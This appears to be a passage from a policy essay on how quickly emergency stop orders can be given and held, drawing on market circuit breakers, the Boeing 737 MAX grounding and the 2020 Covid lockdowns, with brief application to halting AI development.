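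A narrower fix came sooner. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, regulators approved five-minute trading pauses for individual large stocks in June 2010, about a month after the crash. But a single mistaken trade at a wild price sometimes set off a pause. The SEC later replaced the pauses with price bands that prevent such trades. Despite the false alarms, the quick rule provided some protection while the exchanges worked on a better one.

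### Four halts in March 2020

The redesigned breakers went unused until the Covid-19 pandemic, when they halted the market four times in eight trading days. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by exchanges and trading firms, shows that the 7 percent trigger went off at 9:34:13 a.m. on 9 March, 9:35:44 on 12 March, 9:30:01 on 16 March (one second after the market opened) and 12:56:17 p.m. on 18 March.

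A computer receives a new value of the index every second and compares it with three levels calculated that morning. If the index has fallen far enough, the computer sends a warning message, and the exchanges send out a halt for every stock they list. In March 2020 this promptly stopped trading in all of the more than 9,000 stocks.

The halt took longer, about a minute, at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades futures on share indexes, because it wasn't automated there. The exchange didn't receive the data feed that carried the halt message, so its staff listened to a conference call and stopped trading by hand. Around 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. Some options exchanges were also slow to respond and had to cancel about 5,000 trades.

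A minute is still very fast, and was possible only because people expected the halt. On each of the four days, the New York Stock Exchange opened the call before the index reached the trigger and emailed its existing list of contacts at the other exchanges and the regulators.

A fixed trigger almost eliminates the decision delay, because nobody has to decide anything on the day. But the exchanges and the SEC had taken more than two years to agree on the rule, so the delay came earlier, when it did less harm. A halt also cannot begin until the index reaches the trigger. Futures had already fallen to their overnight limit before three of the four halts, so traders had hours of warning that could not set off the breaker. In 2010 a crash did not set off the trigger at all. Whoever writes such a rule has to choose in advance which sign of danger will count, and an emergency that first shows up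 some other way will still need a human decision.

The halts' effect is less certain than their speed. The Working Group concluded that they calmed the market. The SEC accepted that they had worked mechanically and seemed to do no harm, but found the evidence of calming inconclusive. Three halts came so soon after the opening that there was almost no earlier trading to compare with, and prices usually swing less as the morning goes on. On all four days the index fell further after trading resumed, to lows between 8 and 12 percent below the previous close. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found the halts effective, but it was published by the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group that could be expected to favor them. A 15-minute halt also can't change a real fall in the value of shares, and the economist Hui Chen, quoted by MIT Sloan, questioned whether it was necessary to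 pause so often during "a major fundamental shock".

### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days in January 2016. A fall of 5 percent halted trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 percent closed the market for the day. Prices fell through both levels on the first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

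The exchanges had the authority to stop trading, and their equipment worked as intended. Traders' response to the rule, which they could all read, caused the problem. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had a strong reason to sell immediately.

There had been some warning of this in the American halts of October 1997. Those triggers worked out to about 4.5 and 7 percent, close to the Chinese ones, and the second also closed the market for the day. Reviewers at the time suspected that the narrow gap between the triggers had added to the selling once trading resumed. The current American triggers are six and seven percentage points apart, and only the last, at 20 percent, closes the market for the day.

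Economists call this the magnet effect. Traders who fear that a halt will trap them sell before it comes, and their selling pushes prices towards the trigger. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues used a mathematical model to compare markets with and without a breaker. The breaker generally lowered prices. As the market approached the trigger, prices swung much more sharply and trading surged, which made a halt more likely. Their analysis of trading data supported these predictions.

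Other evidence is mixed. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks that hit upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits was six times as strong when the index was within 3 percent of the market-wide trigger. But *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that limits on individual stocks had the opposite of a magnet effect, and describes earlier findings as controversial.

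The Working Group found no magnet effect at the American 7 and 13 percent levels. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07 percent and then turned back, and on 16 March it fell 12.18 percent without reaching 13. This evidence is weak, because the index had fallen at least 6 percent on only five days since the exchanges adopted the new rules, and on four of them it went on to reach 7. A magnet effect might explain that, but so might the pandemic. Three of those falls also happened within six minutes of the opening, after futures had fallen overnight, so share traders had little time to rush to sell before a halt.

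The magnet effect seems most dangerous when the next halt is close and would last a long time. It also depends on people gaining something by acting first. Pilots on 11 September had nothing to gain by staying in the air, and they didn't know the order was coming. A company that expected the government to halt its AI training at a published threshold might hurry to finish first. Keeping the threshold secret would reduce the rush, but then nobody could rehearse the halt properly, and officials would have to decide on the day. Spacing the thresholds widely and keeping the first pause short looks better.

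### A checklist for the means of stopping

A planner can test an existing way of stopping with four questions. On the morning of 11 September, the FAA did much worse at getting military help than at carrying out the landing order, which makes the two useful to compare.

1. **Who can be reached?** This needs a current list of everyone the order must cover, including those who will not want to obey. When controllers in Boston tried to find fighters, they called a base in Atlantic City that no longer kept any on alert. They didn't know that the military had phased it out.

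2. **By what channel?** Controllers used the radio frequencies they used all day. The FAA and the Pentagon relied on special conference calls. Belger assumed that the military was listening to the FAA's call from 9:20, as it had in dozens of earlier hijackings, and didn't check until later. Meanwhile the FAA kept dropping out of the Pentagon's own call, apparently because their secure telephones were incompatible.

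3. **Under what authority?** Sliney could order a landing without asking anyone. For a fighter escort, a controller had to tell a supervisor, who told managers, who told FAA headquarters. Headquarters then had to ask the Pentagon's command centre, which needed approval from the office of the defence secretary before any order went down to the pilots. The Boston controllers skipped all this and telephoned the air defenders directly. Their call gave the military nine minutes' notice of the first crash, the most it had for any of the four planes. Limits on authority matter too. Eberhart could take over the airspace only against an external threat.

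4. **When did they last practise?** The last hijacking that had required controllers and the military to work together was in 1993. FAA managers testified that field staff had refresher training on hijackings every year, but the commission's staff found almost none at headquarters. The stock exchanges do better. The operators of their data feeds run four tests of the circuit breakers a year, and each exchange must join at least two. While preparing for one in 2019, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening on the morning after a 20 percent fall. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the month of the four halts, and first tested it that September.

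## Estimate the delay before the order is given: the Boeing 737 MAX grounding

Officials who can stop something within hours may still take months to decide to do it. The FAA needed only a short order to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, and airlines could obey it the same day. The agency gave the order on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two similar crashes and 135 days after the first.

The MAX, which entered service in May 2017, is an updated version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When the wing met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. It read that angle from a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly even when the angle was safe.

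Most of the dates below come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The report is very critical of Boeing and the FAA.

| Date | Event | Days since the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air crash | 0 |
| 7 November 2018 | FAA sends pilots an emergency directive | 9 |
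| 11 December 2018 | FAA review board considers an estimate of more than 15 further crashes | 43 |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines crash | 132 |
| 11 March 2019 | China grounds the MAX | 133 |
| 12 March 2019 | Europe grounds the MAX | 134 |
| 13 March 2019 | The United States grounds the MAX | 135 |
| 18 November 2020 | FAA lifts its order | 751 |

### From the first crash to the second

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. MCAS had activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. In an emergency directive, the FAA warned that a faulty sensor could force the nose down and told pilots to follow an existing procedure. The directive didn't mention MCAS, which most MAX pilots had never heard of. The FAA had cut the name from a draft, later explaining that an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in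 an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive left pilots with a poor understanding of the system and should have required training.

The directive was a stopgap until Boeing changed the design, which the FAA had already decided it must do. On 27 November a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". From then on the FAA was relying on the redesign, a response that had to be built, to remove the danger, and on pilots to contain it in the meantime.

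In early December the FAA estimated that, even with the directive in force, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over its lifetime if Boeing never fixed MCAS. The House committee points out that this averages one crash every two years for 30 years, and accuses the FAA of gambling with the public's safety.

That average overstates the near-term risk implied by the FAA's estimate, because it covers a planned fleet of 4,800 aircraft and far fewer were flying. If every aircraft carried the same risk, 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years would be one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. A fleet of 387, the number in service by March, would then have had about a 2.5 percent chance of a crash between the December review and the end of July. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July, so an official who believed the estimate could have thought it reasonable to wait.

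But there was good reason to doubt the estimate, which assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, when FAA guidance assumed four, and had called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing ever told the FAA. The MAX's record was also much worse than one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Boeing had delivered about 240 aircraft in the 17 months before the Lion Air crash, or roughly 170 aircraft-years if deliveries were steady. One crash is very little data, but the FAA was in effect assuming that its directive, which didn't name the system, had made the aircraft more than fifty times safer.

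Congress later ordered an independent review of the FAA's method of estimating risk. The Columbian reports that FAA management declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the reviewers.

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the company was aiming to finish the new software by 12 April 2019. The second crash happened 33 days before that date.

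### Three and a half days in March

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded its MAX fleet the next day. The FAA told other regulators it did not yet have data to justify any conclusion or action. By 12 March, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and Singapore had also grounded the aircraft.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's order, *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019), took effect that day at 19:00 UTC, 3 p.m. in Washington. About three hours later, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said his agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning Boeing called the FAA with new evidence, and the FAA grounded the MAX at 3 p.m., exactly a day after Europe and about 85 hours after the crash.

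The order was simple to carry out. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) let planes already in the air finish their flights but not take off again. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that a flight-tracking map showed around three dozen in the air at the time of the announcement. If the last of them landed six hours later, the FAA had taken 540 times as long to decide as airlines took to comply. The order also allowed for flights without passengers to storage or repair bases, and for the test flights Boeing would need to get a new design approved.

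### What the FAA was waiting for

The FAA had a reasonable case for waiting after the second crash. Two crashes of a new aircraft within five months need not have the same cause, and investigators had not yet read the Ethiopian flight recorders. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing told Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, that searchers had found a part of the mechanism that moves the wing flaps. The part showed that the flaps had been retracted, so MCAS, which works only when they are, could have caused the crash. Boeing also showed that the two planes had followed similar paths. Bahrami then went to Elwell's office and told him, "we need to ground the fleet".

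A 2023 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that individual FAA engineers in Seattle had wanted to act sooner. They recommended grounding the MAX while the investigation continued, because the crashes looked alike. One of them calculated in a draft analysis that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. An official quoted in The Independent interpreted the draft as showing a 25 percent chance of an accident within 60 days. Nobody finished the analysis or sent it to managers for review, because detailed flight data was missing.

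Press accounts of the inspector general's report disagree about what happened next. Wallace wrote for CNN that the FAA "initially overrode" its engineers, though he also noted data suggesting that the crashes had different causes. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* instead describes a delay to obtain and interpret better data. HSToday reported that the FAA's steps were consistent with its usual process for assessing risk after an accident. This suggests that a planner should expect a similar delay from an agency that follows its procedures, though it doesn't excuse the FAA's delay.

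The engineer's draft also allows a rough estimate of the risk during each wait. A 25 percent chance over 60 days, spread evenly, is about 1.4 percent over three days, and less once other countries had grounded their planes. Over the 132 days between the crashes, the same rate gives 47 percent. The FAA didn't have this estimate before the second crash, but it suggests that the delay in March added far less danger than the wait over the winter.

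During those months the FAA depended on Boeing for much of what it knew. Insurance Journal reports that the FAA had handed final approval of MCAS back to the company late in the original approval process. FAA engineers did not fully understand the system until after the Lion Air crash, and The Columbian reports that they asked detailed questions about it in January 2019. At the end of that month, Boeing was still arguing that the differences MCAS introduced did not affect flight safety. The FAA's draft review of MCAS was with its managers when the second plane crashed.

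FAA officials also believed pilots could cope. Bahrami told the House committee's staff that pilots "are part of the system", and agreed that the FAA had decided the software changes could wait. In February he and his colleagues had described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the grounding, testified that the FAA hadn't known the root cause when it estimated the risk, but he later wrote to the committee that after the crash it did know a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. The committee seems right that the FAA knew enough to question its reliance on pilots, even without a final accident report.

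The evidence that cost delayed the grounding is weaker. The committee documents cost and schedule pressure mainly in how Boeing designed and built the aircraft, and much less in the FAA's decision to let it fly. Boeing had a lot to lose from a halt, and an FAA official who grounded a sound aircraft would have had to explain a very expensive mistake. Fear of a false alarm probably contributed, though this is an inference. In his statement, Elwell treated grounding as the choice that needed proof. When the FAA acted, it cited only "some similarities" and the possibility of a shared cause, which is close to what the Seattle engineers had already argued.

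### How other countries' orders changed the choice

Foreign regulators had asked for less proof. EASA's order first cites an accident whose exact causes were "still being investigated" and the FAA's own directive from November. Officials in different countries looked at largely the same public facts and decided one, two or three days after the crash.

Each foreign order made continued flying harder to defend. American airlines operated 74 of the world's 387 MAX aircraft, so by 13 March the FAA was deciding whether to ground less than a fifth of the fleet. Grounding those planes would add fairly little to the damage Boeing had already suffered. A third crash, on an American airline after most other regulators had grounded the plane, would have been much worse for the FAA than a crash while all regulators were still waiting.

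Boeing's explanation suggests that this pressure mattered. According to Business Jet Traveler, the company said it had recommended the suspension partly "to reassure the flying public", while keeping "full confidence" in the aircraft. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) likewise presents the order as a retreat after dozens of countries had already acted. The FAA attributed its decision to the new evidence, which did arrive that morning. Since the pressure and the evidence came together, nobody can say how long the FAA would have waited with only one of them. An estimate for a regulator with no foreign counterparts should probably allow more than three days, because no other regulator would act before it.

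### Twenty months to fix the aircraft

Boeing expected the fix to take six weeks, but it took almost two years from the day its official described it. FAA engineers, foreign regulators and independent panels identified seven safety issues connected with the crashes, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Boeing then submitted software that used both of the aircraft's flight control computers at once, and this new design required several tests of how it handled failures.

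The work also uncovered faults unrelated to MCAS. In January 2020 both computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly after an update, although the same software had worked in simulators. In April Boeing announced two more software problems. Wires ran too close together in about 12 places, and the FAA rejected Boeing's request to leave them as they were. Inspectors found debris, such as rags and tools, in about half of some 400 undelivered aircraft. Once the MAX was grounded, the FAA had little reason to let it fly again with known defects, so the list of repairs grew.

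The grounding covered flying but not manufacturing. In April 2019 Boeing cut production from 52 aircraft a month to 42. It did not suspend production until January 2020, when it had about 400 aircraft in storage, all of which would also need the new design.

The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, 616 days after giving it. Airlines could resume flights only after meeting the conditions in the FAA's rescission order (2020), which included the design changes, maintenance on each aircraft and new training for pilots. In January 2019, Boeing had proposed that pilots need only read written material about MCAS.

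A later grounding ended much sooner because there was less to build. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737-9 over Portland, Oregon. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours. On 24 January, 19 days after the accident, it approved an inspection procedure, and airlines could return each plane to service once it passed.

Expecting a quick repair can also delay the order to stop. In late 2018 the choice seemed to be between grounding the MAX and flying it for a few more weeks or months. If officials had known the fix would take until November 2020, they would have had to justify flying a growing fleet for two years, which would have been far harder.

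### A method for estimating the delay

One can estimate the decision delay for a proposed stop order by dating the first usable sign of danger, the first proposal to stop, and the order itself in several comparable emergencies. The cases so far had the following delays from sign to order.

| Case | First usable sign | Order | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing all aircraft | Second crash in New York, 11 September 2001 | The same morning | 42 minutes |
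| Boeing 737-9 | Panel blows out, 5 January 2024 | Within hours | Less than a day |
| 737 MAX, from the second crash | 10 March 2019 | 13 March 2019 | 3½ days |
| Boeing 787 | Battery fire in Boston, 7 January 2013 | 16 January 2013 | 9 days |
| Deepwater drilling | Blowout, 20 April 2010 | 28 May 2010 | 38 days |
| 737 MAX, from the first crash | 29 October 2018 | 13 March 2019 | 135 days |

The longest delay is more than 4,000 times the shortest, so an average would be less useful than the cases that most resemble the emergency in question. Decisions took hours when the danger was plain to everyone and the activity obviously had to stop, but weeks or months when people disagreed about the cause or thought a lesser measure would do. For a danger that grows while officials argue, the late lockdown decisions of 2020 are a closer match than the landing order. The US order of June 2026 on AI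 models now provides a case involving AI.

The first sign should be one that people could have recognised at the time. The Lion Air crash meets this test, because within nine days the FAA had warned pilots that a faulty sensor could drive the plane into the ground. The FAA apparently never heard of Boeing's 2012 simulator test, so that test can't be the first sign for the FAA. When the right starting date is arguable, as it is for the MAX, the planner can calculate the delay from each candidate date and include the longer delay in the range.

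The inspector general described recommendations from FAA engineers to ground the plane. These came after the second crash, so the FAA took at most three and a half days to act on them. If no one inside the agency had proposed a grounding earlier, most of the delay came before the proposal, and quicker meetings in March would have saved very little time. It might have helped to give someone the job of arguing for a halt after the first crash, with a date by which managers had to answer.

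A list of past stop orders leaves out the emergencies in which officials never gave one. After engine smoke incidents on the MAX in 2023, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that the permanent fix still had to be installed across the fleet. Cases like this belong in the comparison as delays with no end date, because the range of delays will look too short without them.

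The planner then adds the full range of decision delays to the execution time and compares the totals with the warning time. For the MAX, the warning time was the 132 days between the crashes. An order that took six hours to carry out would have prevented the second crash if the decision had taken 38 days, but not if it had taken 135. If a proposed halt would take effect in time only at the short end of the range, officials should agree in advance on what will trigger it, as the stock exchanges did.

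## Work out how long the stop must hold and what it buys: the 2020 lockdowns

The 737 MAX could stay grounded for twenty months because airlines had other aircraft to fly. Few activities are that easy to do without. If the danger will return when the activity resumes, a stop order only delays the harm, and its value depends on what people build before it ends. So a planner needs to know how long the stop must hold and whether anyone can keep it in force that long. The lockdowns of 2020 took effect within days, but governments struggled to sustain them.

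### How to calculate the holding time

The calculation uses five quantities, with all times counted from today:

- W is when the harm will arrive if nobody acts.
- S is when the stop takes effect.
- H is the holding time, how long the stop stays in force and people obey it.
- B is when the building response will be ready.
- r is how fast the danger keeps growing during the stop, as a fraction of its former pace. A perfect stop has an r of 0, and a stop that achieves nothing has an r of 1.

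Suppose the danger grows steadily. A stop that lasts H months then uses up only rH months of the remaining warning. It therefore delays the harm by the difference, and the harm arrives at:

W + (1 − r)H

When the stop begins, W − S months of warning remain, and at the slower pace they last (W − S)/r months. If H is longer than that, the harm arrives during the stop, at month S + (W − S)/r, and extending the order achieves nothing.

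The response will be ready in time only if H is at least (B − W)/(1 − r) and the limit does not fall before B. Suppose the harm is three months away, the stop takes effect today and the response takes 18 months to build.

| r | Latest date to which the stop can delay the harm | Holding time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 15 months |
| 0.1 | Month 30 | About 16.7 months |
| 1/6 | Month 18 | 18 months |
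| 0.25 | Month 12 | No holding time is enough |

If the order stops all growth, it can end three months before the response is ready, because the original three months of warning are still unused. Even an order that removes three-quarters of the growth fails here, however long it lasts.

The largest r that still leaves enough time is (W − S)/(B − S). In this example it is about 0.17 if the stop takes effect today, 0.12 if it does so in a month and 0.06 in two months, so a later stop must be much stricter.

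The formula assumes that the danger resumes at its old pace. If people spent the pause preparing to restart at double speed, the last three months of warning would run out in six weeks, so the harm would arrive at month 16.5 even after a perfect 15-month stop. The formula also assumes that the stop doesn't slow the building work, as a ban on all deepwater drilling would have slowed BP's relief wells. For an AI halt, r would be the share of progress that continues despite the halt.

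Infections multiply, so in an epidemic the number of doublings grows at a steady rate. A strict lockdown can make infections fall, which makes r negative. Suppose infections double every three days before a lockdown and halve every 14 days during it. Then r, the rate during the lockdown divided by the rate before it, is −3/14, or about −0.2, and hospitals are overwhelmed about 1.2 weeks later for each week of lockdown.

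By the same numbers, waiting one more week to lock down lets infections grow about fivefold, and the lockdown then takes nearly five weeks to bring them back down. If infections were doubling only once a week, undoing a week's wait would take two weeks.

### The orders of early 2020

| Place | Order announced | In force | First easing | Days held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 23 January, about 2 a.m. | 23 January, 10 a.m. | 8 April | 76 |
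| Italy | 9 March | 10 March | 4 May | 55 |
| Six San Francisco Bay Area counties | 16 March | 17 March | 4 May | 48 |
| California | 19 March | 19 March | 8 May | 50 |
| New York State | 20 March | 22 March | 15 May | 54 |
| England | 23 March | 23 March in practice, 26 March in law | 13 May | 51 |

These orders took between a few hours and three days to come into force, and governments then kept them in place for seven to eleven weeks. Some lockdowns began in smaller areas. Italy closed off eleven northern towns in February, then Lombardy and some neighbouring provinces on 8 March. In the United States, hundreds of counties ordered people to stay at home before their states did.

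People who heard about an order early could try to escape it. A draft of the Lombardy decree leaked on the evening of 7 March, and some people hurried to catch trains south before it took effect, much as traders sell before a trading halt. Wuhan's mayor said about five million people had left the city before the lockdown, many of them for the new year holiday.

The Bay Area order was due to end on 7 April. Officials extended it twice, so it lasted more than twice as long as planned before they first eased it. The federal government also extended its "15 Days to Slow the Spread" to about six weeks. The initial end dates may have made the restrictions easier to accept, but they were poor estimates of how long the restrictions would have to last.

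### What a week's delay cost in England

Britain acted late despite having Italy's example to learn from, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance from others and to isolate if they or someone in their household was ill. It ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. The inquiry found that this order came a week too late, and that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had brought in restrictions sooner.

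The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* dates the clear warning to 13 March. By then officials could see that there were several times more cases than they had thought, and that merely slowing the virus risked overwhelming hospitals. The inquiry says decision-makers had not known how far the virus had spread because testing was limited. The decision delay, counted from 13 March, was ten days.

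The inquiry's best-known estimate is that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020. It comes from modelling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, which put the reduction in first-wave deaths at 48 percent. One would expect roughly half as many deaths if infections had doubled once during that week.

Britain's statistics regulator objected to how the inquiry presented the estimate. *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026) says the executive summary was wrong to state that the modelling had "established" the figure. Humpherson had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model started the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, as well as the lockdown. So the estimate compares what happened with a scenario in which the advice came on 9 March and the order on 16 March. An order on 16 March with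 no earlier advice would presumably have saved fewer lives.

Connah, the inquiry's secretary, conceded part of this in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He accepted that "established" was too definitive, but said the finding on timing rested on all the evidence and not on one model. He added that the academic paper behind the estimate had not made clear how it treated the voluntary measures. Other critics, the professors Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, went further and accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact, according to Johnston (2026) in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

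The case for acting earlier doesn't depend on the exact number, because infections were growing quickly and an earlier stop would have begun from a lower level. But the 23,000 doesn't measure what a legal order alone achieves in a week, because the model also moved the advice earlier.

England waited longer before its second lockdown than before its first. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* reports that the government announced the second on 31 October 2020, six weeks after advisers first recommended restrictions. It attributes much of the delay to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, repeatedly changing his mind. Officials knew far more about the virus by then and had already imposed one lockdown, but this did not make the decision faster. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly that autumn and avoided a second national lockdown.

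### How much did the orders add to people's own caution?

The value of an order is the difference between what people did under it and what they would have done anyway. In March 2020 many people were already staying at home. The journalist Michael Simmons argues that cases in Britain and elsewhere peaked before lockdowns began, and that phone data show people were taking precautions by then. He also argues that first-wave deaths in Sweden, which had no general lockdown, followed nearly the same path as Britain's.

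The timing of deaths gives this argument some support. Wood, Wit and colleagues point out that Britain's Covid deaths, intensive care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April, 18 days after the lockdown announcement and earlier than policymakers expected. If fatal infections took about three weeks to kill, the infections behind the peak in deaths happened around 20 March, before anyone had to stay at home.

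Government action may still have been necessary. By 20 March the official advice had been in place for four days, and some of the caution was a response to it. Sweden is also a weak example of a country without restrictions, since it banned large gatherings. It also had many times more deaths per person than Norway or Finland.

Evidence at the time suggested that advice was not enough. On 22 March London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Johnson that shopping areas were busy and too many people were still using public transport, according to the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. His letter describes one weekend and can't show how much infection the crowds caused.

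Brotherhood, Kircher and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Age-based Policies for Pandemics*, used a model to calculate that voluntary action and lockdown together reduced American deaths by 80 percent. Because the figure combines both effects, it doesn't settle the dispute over how much the orders contributed.

The orders probably mattered most after infections had stopped rising. People who are careful because infections are high tend to relax as infections fall, so caution alone is likely to hold infections roughly level, with r in the formula near zero. An order that keeps people at home while infections fall can push r below zero, which gains more time for each week it lasts. If this is right, lockdowns caused part of the fall in infections but not all of it, and judging them only by whether they caused the peak undervalues them.

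### Why it was hard to hold the lockdown

Keeping a lockdown in place was extremely expensive. In April 2020 Britain's output was about a quarter below its February level. Annual output was a little over £2 trillion, so the loss was roughly £10 billion a week, although people's caution and the worldwide slump would have caused some of it without any order.

People also needed income while they stayed at home, and the government had no system for paying it. On 20 March it announced the furlough scheme, which would pay most of the wages of employees who had no work to do. Employers couldn't claim the money until 20 April, four weeks into the lockdown, and many had to pay the wages themselves until then. Even so, officials set the scheme up quickly, because employers already sent details of their employees' pay to the tax authority.

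It had no equally up-to-date record for the self-employed. Their scheme opened on 13 May, the day England began easing the lockdown. People stayed at home before the money arrived, probably in part because they trusted that it would come. A government with less credit or weaker tax records might not have been able to rely on that trust.

Support was slowest for low-paid workers who had to self-isolate. A £500 payment for them began only on 28 September 2020. Nottingham Trent University's *Financial support and self-isolation* (2026) describes financial hardship as a significant barrier to self-isolation. It draws on research that Richard Machin, a social policy expert at the university, contributed to the inquiry.

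Most people obeyed the first lockdown. About 27 million watched Johnson announce it, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the "Stay At Home" message was effective at maximising compliance. The message was easy to follow because it was simple, but it also discouraged some people who needed medical treatment from leaving home.

The rules became harder to know as the governments relaxed them. Britain had relied on public health law, which left Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to make their own decisions. In May the UK government replaced "Stay At Home" with "Stay Alert". The change applied only in England, but the government ran the new campaign across all four nations. It had bought advertisements wrapped around national newspapers, very few of which had separate Welsh editions. The day after Johnson announced the change, a senior minister, Dominic Raab, wrongly said that people could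 meet two members of another household at once.

The police had to enforce rules that the public often couldn't tell apart from advice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that this confusion made enforcement legally uncertain in some cases and practically impossible in others. Allegations that ministers and advisers had broken the rules also damaged trust. In Northern Ireland, the deputy first minister attended a large funeral in June 2020, and the first minister then refused to hold joint press conferences with her for about ten weeks. The inquiry concluded that this undermined communication with the public.

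Every extension gave opponents another chance to end the restrictions. Northern Ireland's government imposed four weeks of restrictions in October 2020, although its advisers wanted six. In November its health minister asked for two more weeks, then for one. Ministers from one party used a special voting rule to block both proposals, even though the chief medical officer had advised that keeping some restrictions was better than letting them all lapse. The government eventually agreed on a one-week extension on the fourth day of the meeting, just as the rules were about to expire. A planner should therefore ask who can renew an order as well as who can give it.

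None of Britain's four governments began the first lockdown with a plan for when or how to end it. They hadn't estimated B in the formula, so they couldn't say what H had to be. They also paid too little attention to the possibility of a second wave. If they had set a restart condition at the beginning, people would have known what they were waiting for, and officials would have had a reason to resist pressure to open early. In July England lifted most of its restrictions despite advice that this was high-risk.

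### The Nightingale hospitals

The first lockdown was partly meant to give hospitals time to expand. According to a private government message from mid-March, quoted by the Saudi Gazette, the aim was to "stop NHS collapse and buy time to increase capacity". On 24 March the health secretary announced a temporary hospital in a London exhibition centre, the first of seven Nightingale hospitals in England. It opened on 3 April with about 500 beds and room for 4,000.

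Ten days was very fast for building the London Nightingale, but the building was the easiest part of the hospital to supply. At full size, the hospital would have needed up to 16,000 staff. A ventilated patient in England normally has a dedicated intensive care nurse, but the Nightingale planned to have one for every six patients, helped by less specialised staff.

Dalton's *Covid-19 inquiry latest* reports that, according to England's former chief nursing officer, the health service began the pandemic 40,000 nurses short. A nursing degree takes three years, and intensive care requires further training, so staffing the Nightingale meant taking nurses from other hospitals that were also filling up.

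The London Nightingale hospital treated only 54 patients that spring, partly because it lacked staff. It was also less needed because existing hospitals made room by postponing other treatment, and intensive care occupancy peaked within about a week of its opening. So we can't tell from its low use exactly how many patients it could have treated. But building the wards was never the longest step in adding intensive care capacity, so finishing them sooner would have added very little.

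Existing hospitals treated most of the patients. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) concluded that healthcare systems "came close to collapse". Tonkin (2026), in *‘Almost superhuman’ staff saved NHS from Covid disaster, inquiry finds*, reports that the inquiry credited doctors and other staff with preventing collapse. Their efforts also gained time, but the staff suffered as a result.

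### What preparation time is worth

Building capacity without slowing the danger often gains little time. If infections double every three days, doubling the staffed intensive care beds makes them last only three days longer. The stop order and the building response therefore depended on each other. The lockdown kept patients from outnumbering beds, and more beds would have let officials accept more infections before locking down or after reopening.

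Jain and Rayal (2022), in *Managing medical equipment capacity with early spread of infection in a region*, modelled this trade-off mathematically. They assume that infections grow at a rate that varies randomly around an average, which a decision-maker can lower by imposing a shutdown. They then calculate the chance that the need for equipment will exceed the supply at any point during a given period. An earlier or stricter shutdown can make up for a shortage of equipment, as can reusing the equipment a region already has. How much equipment a region should have depends on how long it expects to wait for a cure and how it weighs the harm of a shutdown against the harm of running out.

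The results also suggest that sharing equipment between two regions helps when their infections peak at different times, but may not help when supplies are already tight. Travel between the regions can reduce the benefit by bringing the peaks closer together. The same reasoning probably applies to moving nurses between hospitals. The model doesn't cover how a region acquires its equipment, so a planner still has to estimate B separately.

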